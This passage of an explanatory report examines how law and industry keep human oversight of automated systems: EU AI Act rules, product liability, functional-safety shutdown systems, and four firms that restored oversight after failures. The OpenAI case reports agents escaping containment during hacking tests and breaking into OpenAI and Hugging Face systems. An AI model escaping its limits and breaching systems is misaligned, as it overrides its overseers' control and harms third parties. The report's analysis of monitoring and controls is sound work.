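| Tracks parcels and tells an employee when one goes astray | No | It doesn't evaluate workers |

In some of the power-grid examples, a person's role helps keep an AI system out of the high-risk class. A system that warns of a likely power cut is exempt partly because a control-room operator decides how to respond. A utility could therefore avoid some legal duties by leaving the decision to its staff. In employment, however, the guidance classes a ride-hailing platform's pay algorithm as high-risk even though people formally oversee it, because in practice the algorithm sets the pay and appeals rarely change the result.

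Writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses, so an agent that writes a company's invoicing program does not become high-risk just because nobody reads the code. But a company probably couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring decision among several agents, because the draft guidelines also cover linked agents whose actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

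### A rule postponed before it began

Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. The July law postponed that date by 16 months, and the date for regulated products by a year. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that industry and member states had objected because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

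Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to lobby for weaker rules as automation makes them richer. The postponement partly fits that prediction, although the standards were in fact late. Lawmakers also rejected a proposal that would have let developers stop registering systems they judge exempt from the high-risk rules.

Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a manufacturer sells one unit in time, later units of the same model are exempt too. A machine with fixed software could therefore stay exempt for as long as the manufacturer sells it. A service that gets a new AI model every few months would probably lose the exemption quickly. Developers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

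### Driverless tractors and learning guards

The July law also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer could otherwise have faced two assessments of the same AI component, one under each law. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including human oversight. The regulation may therefore apply without these requirements between January 2027 and August 2028, though its general safety requirements will cover machines that use AI.

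Some of those general requirements already concern autonomous machines. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the farm machinery trade association CEMA, describes a supervisor function for machines that move by themselves, such as driverless tractors. The machine sends information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must also stay within a defined area, using physical borders or sensors that detect obstacles. The supervisor can work remotely, with nobody in the field or on the factory floor.

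The regulation is stricter about AI that protects people. According to the European Parliament, an outside body must assess any safety component whose behaviour can evolve through machine learning. For example, a manufacturer couldn't self-certify such a component to stop a press when it detects a hand nearby.

### Paying for defective software

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, but it doesn't require human oversight. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that it now covers AI and other software. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that it applies to products that reach the market after December 8. Some countries will probably be late, since Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported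 in June that only about a third had published draft laws.

Suppose a faulty update makes a home heating system overheat and start a fire. In an ordinary negligence claim, the owner would have to show that the company had been careless in writing or testing the update. The directive instead requires the owner to show that the software was defective and caused the damage, which is still hard for someone who can't see the code. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists two important changes that make this easier: claimants can get evidence from the company, and courts can in some cases presume the defect or the causal link.

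The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) is much less help to businesses, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A company that loses money because software paid the wrong supplier would have to rely on its contract or on other national law, which the directive leaves in place.

Liability without fault also encourages companies to keep checks that catch errors, whether people or machines carry them out. The heating company owes the same compensation whether ten engineers read the update or none did, so a reviewer saves it money only by catching errors. Under a negligence rule, even a reviewer who barely looked at the update can save the company money, because a signature helps it argue that it took care.

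### Permission that a regulator can withdraw

American regulation of software has mostly come after harm occurs, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*. California's rules for driverless cars combine this approach with advance permission. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before its cars can carry passengers without a driver, and the DMV can restrict the permit when something goes wrong.

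The DMV can respond to what the cars do on the road, whereas EU lawmakers have to predict which uses will be dangerous. But responding afterwards exposes the public to the danger first, and it depends on the regulator finding out. Finding out is fairly easy when a car drives into roadworks in front of witnesses, but much harder when an agent makes mistakes inside a company's accounts.

### Why a learned controller needs a separate shutdown system

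The EU's infrastructure examples cover water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital networks, so an AI controller in a chemical plant like the one at Yokkaichi might not fall under them. Functional safety standards, which cover equipment that must work when something else has failed, would still limit what it could do. The basic international standard is IEC 61508, and the process industry has its own version, IEC 61511. These standards are not laws in themselves, but regulators, insurers and customers often expect companies to follow them.

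In a typical plant, one system controls the process and another waits to shut it down. The shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves. It does nothing until a reading crosses a limit, and then it forces the process into a safe state. Engineers keep it separate so that one fault can't both cause an emergency and disable the protection against it. They also have to state how likely it is to fail when the plant needs it. For equipment that a plant rarely needs, IEC 61508 defines four levels:

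| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose an AI system runs a distillation column and lets the pressure rise dangerously once every five years. A relief valve normally releases the pressure, but it sticks one time in 100. With no other protection, the column would burst about once every 500 years. If the company will accept one burst in 100,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in 200 emergencies, which puts it at level 2.

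Meeting that target takes regular human work. Suppose that once every 100 years on average, part of the shutdown system breaks without anyone noticing, and that technicians test the system once a year. A fault then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the system is out of order 1 day in 200. If technicians tested it only every two years, it would be out of order 1 day in 100, and the plant would miss its target.

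Suppose the company let the AI handle the shutdown too, and one in ten of the AI's dangerous mistakes came from misjudging the state of the column. In those cases the AI wouldn't recognize the emergency either, so its shutdown would fail at least one time in ten. The column would then burst about once every 5,000 years, 20 times as often as the company accepts.

Testing could show that the AI misses fewer emergencies than this, but engineers would need to see it handle about 600 emergencies without a failure to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 200. A simulator could run 600 in an afternoon, but the engineers would have to show that the simulated emergencies resembled real ones.

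Improving the AI doesn't remove the need for a separate system. Even if the AI lost control only once every 50 years, there would still be one burst every 5,000 years with the relief valve as the only protection. Under IEC 61511, engineers also may not assume that an ordinary controller fails dangerously less often than about once every 11 years unless they build it to the safety standard. Building a neural network to that standard is difficult because nobody can trace its behaviour to a written specification.

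Functional safety keeps a learned controller from being the last barrier, but it doesn't require anyone to be in the control room. It can help a company remove people, because a plant that reliably shuts itself down needs less watching. It also depends on having a safe state to return to. A process column has one, but stopping an agent that has just emailed customer records to the wrong company doesn't undo the disclosure.

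### Who answers for code that nobody read

A Stanford Law School article discusses StrongDM, whose AI agents write and test security software that no employee reads. If that software failed because of an error no person saw, the liable party might be the three engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the AI model or the company that sold the product. According to the article, product liability, professional licensing and warranties were all developed without unreviewed software in mind.

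The new European directive is fairly clear that a manufacturer must pay if its software injures someone or damages private property, no matter how it produced the code. But StrongDM's customers are businesses, and the most likely harm is a security breach, where responsibility would depend mainly on the contract. Stanford Law School points out that software contracts still use almost the same disclaimers as when engineers wrote and reviewed every line.

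In a hypothetical contract, a software company caps its liability at $100,000, while a serious flaw would cost its customer $5 million. There is a 5% chance of such a flaw each year, and an annual human review that costs $50,000 would catch 60% of them. The review would reduce the customer's losses by an average of $150,000 a year, three times its cost, but would save the company only $3,000 a year in compensation. Unless the company also expects to lose a lot of business over a flaw, it will skip the review.

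The customer could pay extra for reviewed code, but would need a way to compare sellers. An honest seller might say that agents wrote the program, other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and the score passed the seller's threshold. Stanford Law School notes that no industry standard sets a passing score, and that auditors have no method for checking such a claim.

One possible remedy is a warranty tied to test scores or to how closely the copies match the real services. The article says no company has offered one. Insurers have no category for software made this way, and investors would see the warranty as voluntarily taking on liability.

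Courts could still find a company negligent for leaving code unread. Under Hand's test, a court would compare the cost of reading the code with the losses that reading it would probably have prevented. Perversely, a company whose agents write more code could more easily argue that reading it all would have cost too much, though a court might answer that the company chose to produce that much.

### Four companies that reversed course

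Companies also restrict automation after failures, sometimes without outside pressure. In four well-known cases, the work people came back to do varied widely.

| Case | What failed | Who forced the change | What came back | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2018 | Robots and conveyors held up production | Tesla's management | Workers on the assembly line | Partly |
| Klarna, 2025 | AI customer service was not good enough | Klarna's management | The option of talking to a person | AI kept most of the work |
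| OpenAI, July 2026 | Agents escaped their limits and broke into computer systems | OpenAI, after a security alert | Tighter limits, more monitoring and rules for stopping work | The training pause lasted two weeks, and the new rules outlasted it |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars drove into closed construction zones | California's DMV | A ban on driverless freeway trips | Still in force in mid-November |

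Tesla planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, but in late March 2018 it was making only about 2,000. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that April that excessive automation had been a mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors, hired more workers and set up another assembly line in a large tent. It reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June.

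Tesla brought people back mainly to do the work the robots had failed at, rather than to oversee the robots. It didn't give up on automation, and now reports that its Nevada plant is 90% automated, though that plant does different work.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a person. These recruits handled exceptions, while AI continued to do most of the work. By November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff.

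OpenAI's case is closer to a loss of control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal tests of its models' hacking skills, in which agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One OpenAI team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't know how serious those signs were, and testing resumed.

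A security alert on July 19 led to a wider investigation. The next day OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI already had a monitoring system that could have helped, but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires monitoring whenever models above a certain capability use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Earlier, the tests had been allowed to continue despite uncertainty. OpenAI eventually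 wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, which people would only review afterwards.

Stricter oversight of one AI system can also shift work to less restricted ones without reducing the total much. On August 7, OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power that researchers gave to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but their increased use of other models replaced about 85% of the reduction.

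OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore did not cover the events of July 19 that led to the shutdown.

Waymo is the only one of the four that a regulator forced to change. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that, despite the headline, the DMV's November 11 order applied only in California, and Waymo chose to pause freeway rides elsewhere. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the problem continued after the company took corrective steps.

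After the order, Waymo's taxis continued to carry passengers on city streets without drivers, and freeways had been open to them in only five of 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo would continue testing with trained specialists.

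Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to freeway rides in the state in 2026, so Waymo had resumed them after the first. It can do so again once it shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. If better software is enough to satisfy the DMV, the restriction will end without a lasting increase in human oversight.

### Whether oversight returns once a firm has dropped it

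Tesla and Klarna rehired people despite the cost, and OpenAI delayed its own research. None of them needed a law requiring human involvement to do so, and competition didn't stop them. These cases count against the strongest version of the pessimistic view, that firms can't restore oversight once they have given it up.

But all four companies could still stop the failing system, and their customers could manage without it. Waymo's passengers could take a slower route, and Klarna could recruit new staff within months. In Critch's scenario, whole industries depend on one another's machines and have nobody left who can do the work. The four cases are weak evidence of whether oversight could return under those conditions.

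Tesla and the DMV were also responding to failures that were hard to miss. Tesla had built fewer cars than planned, and moving vehicles had put construction crews at risk. Klarna's problem was less obvious, and the company publicly changed course more than a year after its announcement about the AI assistant. Damage that built up slowly across many firms could take much longer to provoke a response.

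Firms that publicly restore oversight are also much easier to find than firms that quietly remove it. Suppose 1,000 firms stop reading their agents' work. Fifty of them have a serious failure, ten of those failures reach the news, and eight of those ten firms bring back their checks. Someone who searches the news will find that 80% of the reported firms restored oversight, but those eight firms are only 0.8% of all the firms that dropped it.

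Some restorations also go unannounced, as when a team turns approvals back on after a bad week, so 0.8% could be far too low. But firms have more reason to announce that they have fixed a publicized failure than to announce that their staff have stopped reading the logs. One firm's failure also doesn't necessarily make others keep human approval. Less than four weeks after OpenAI's shutdown, Anthropic replaced human approval with its AI classifier as the default for some Claude Code users. The change may well have made the product safer, but it also reduced human involvement.
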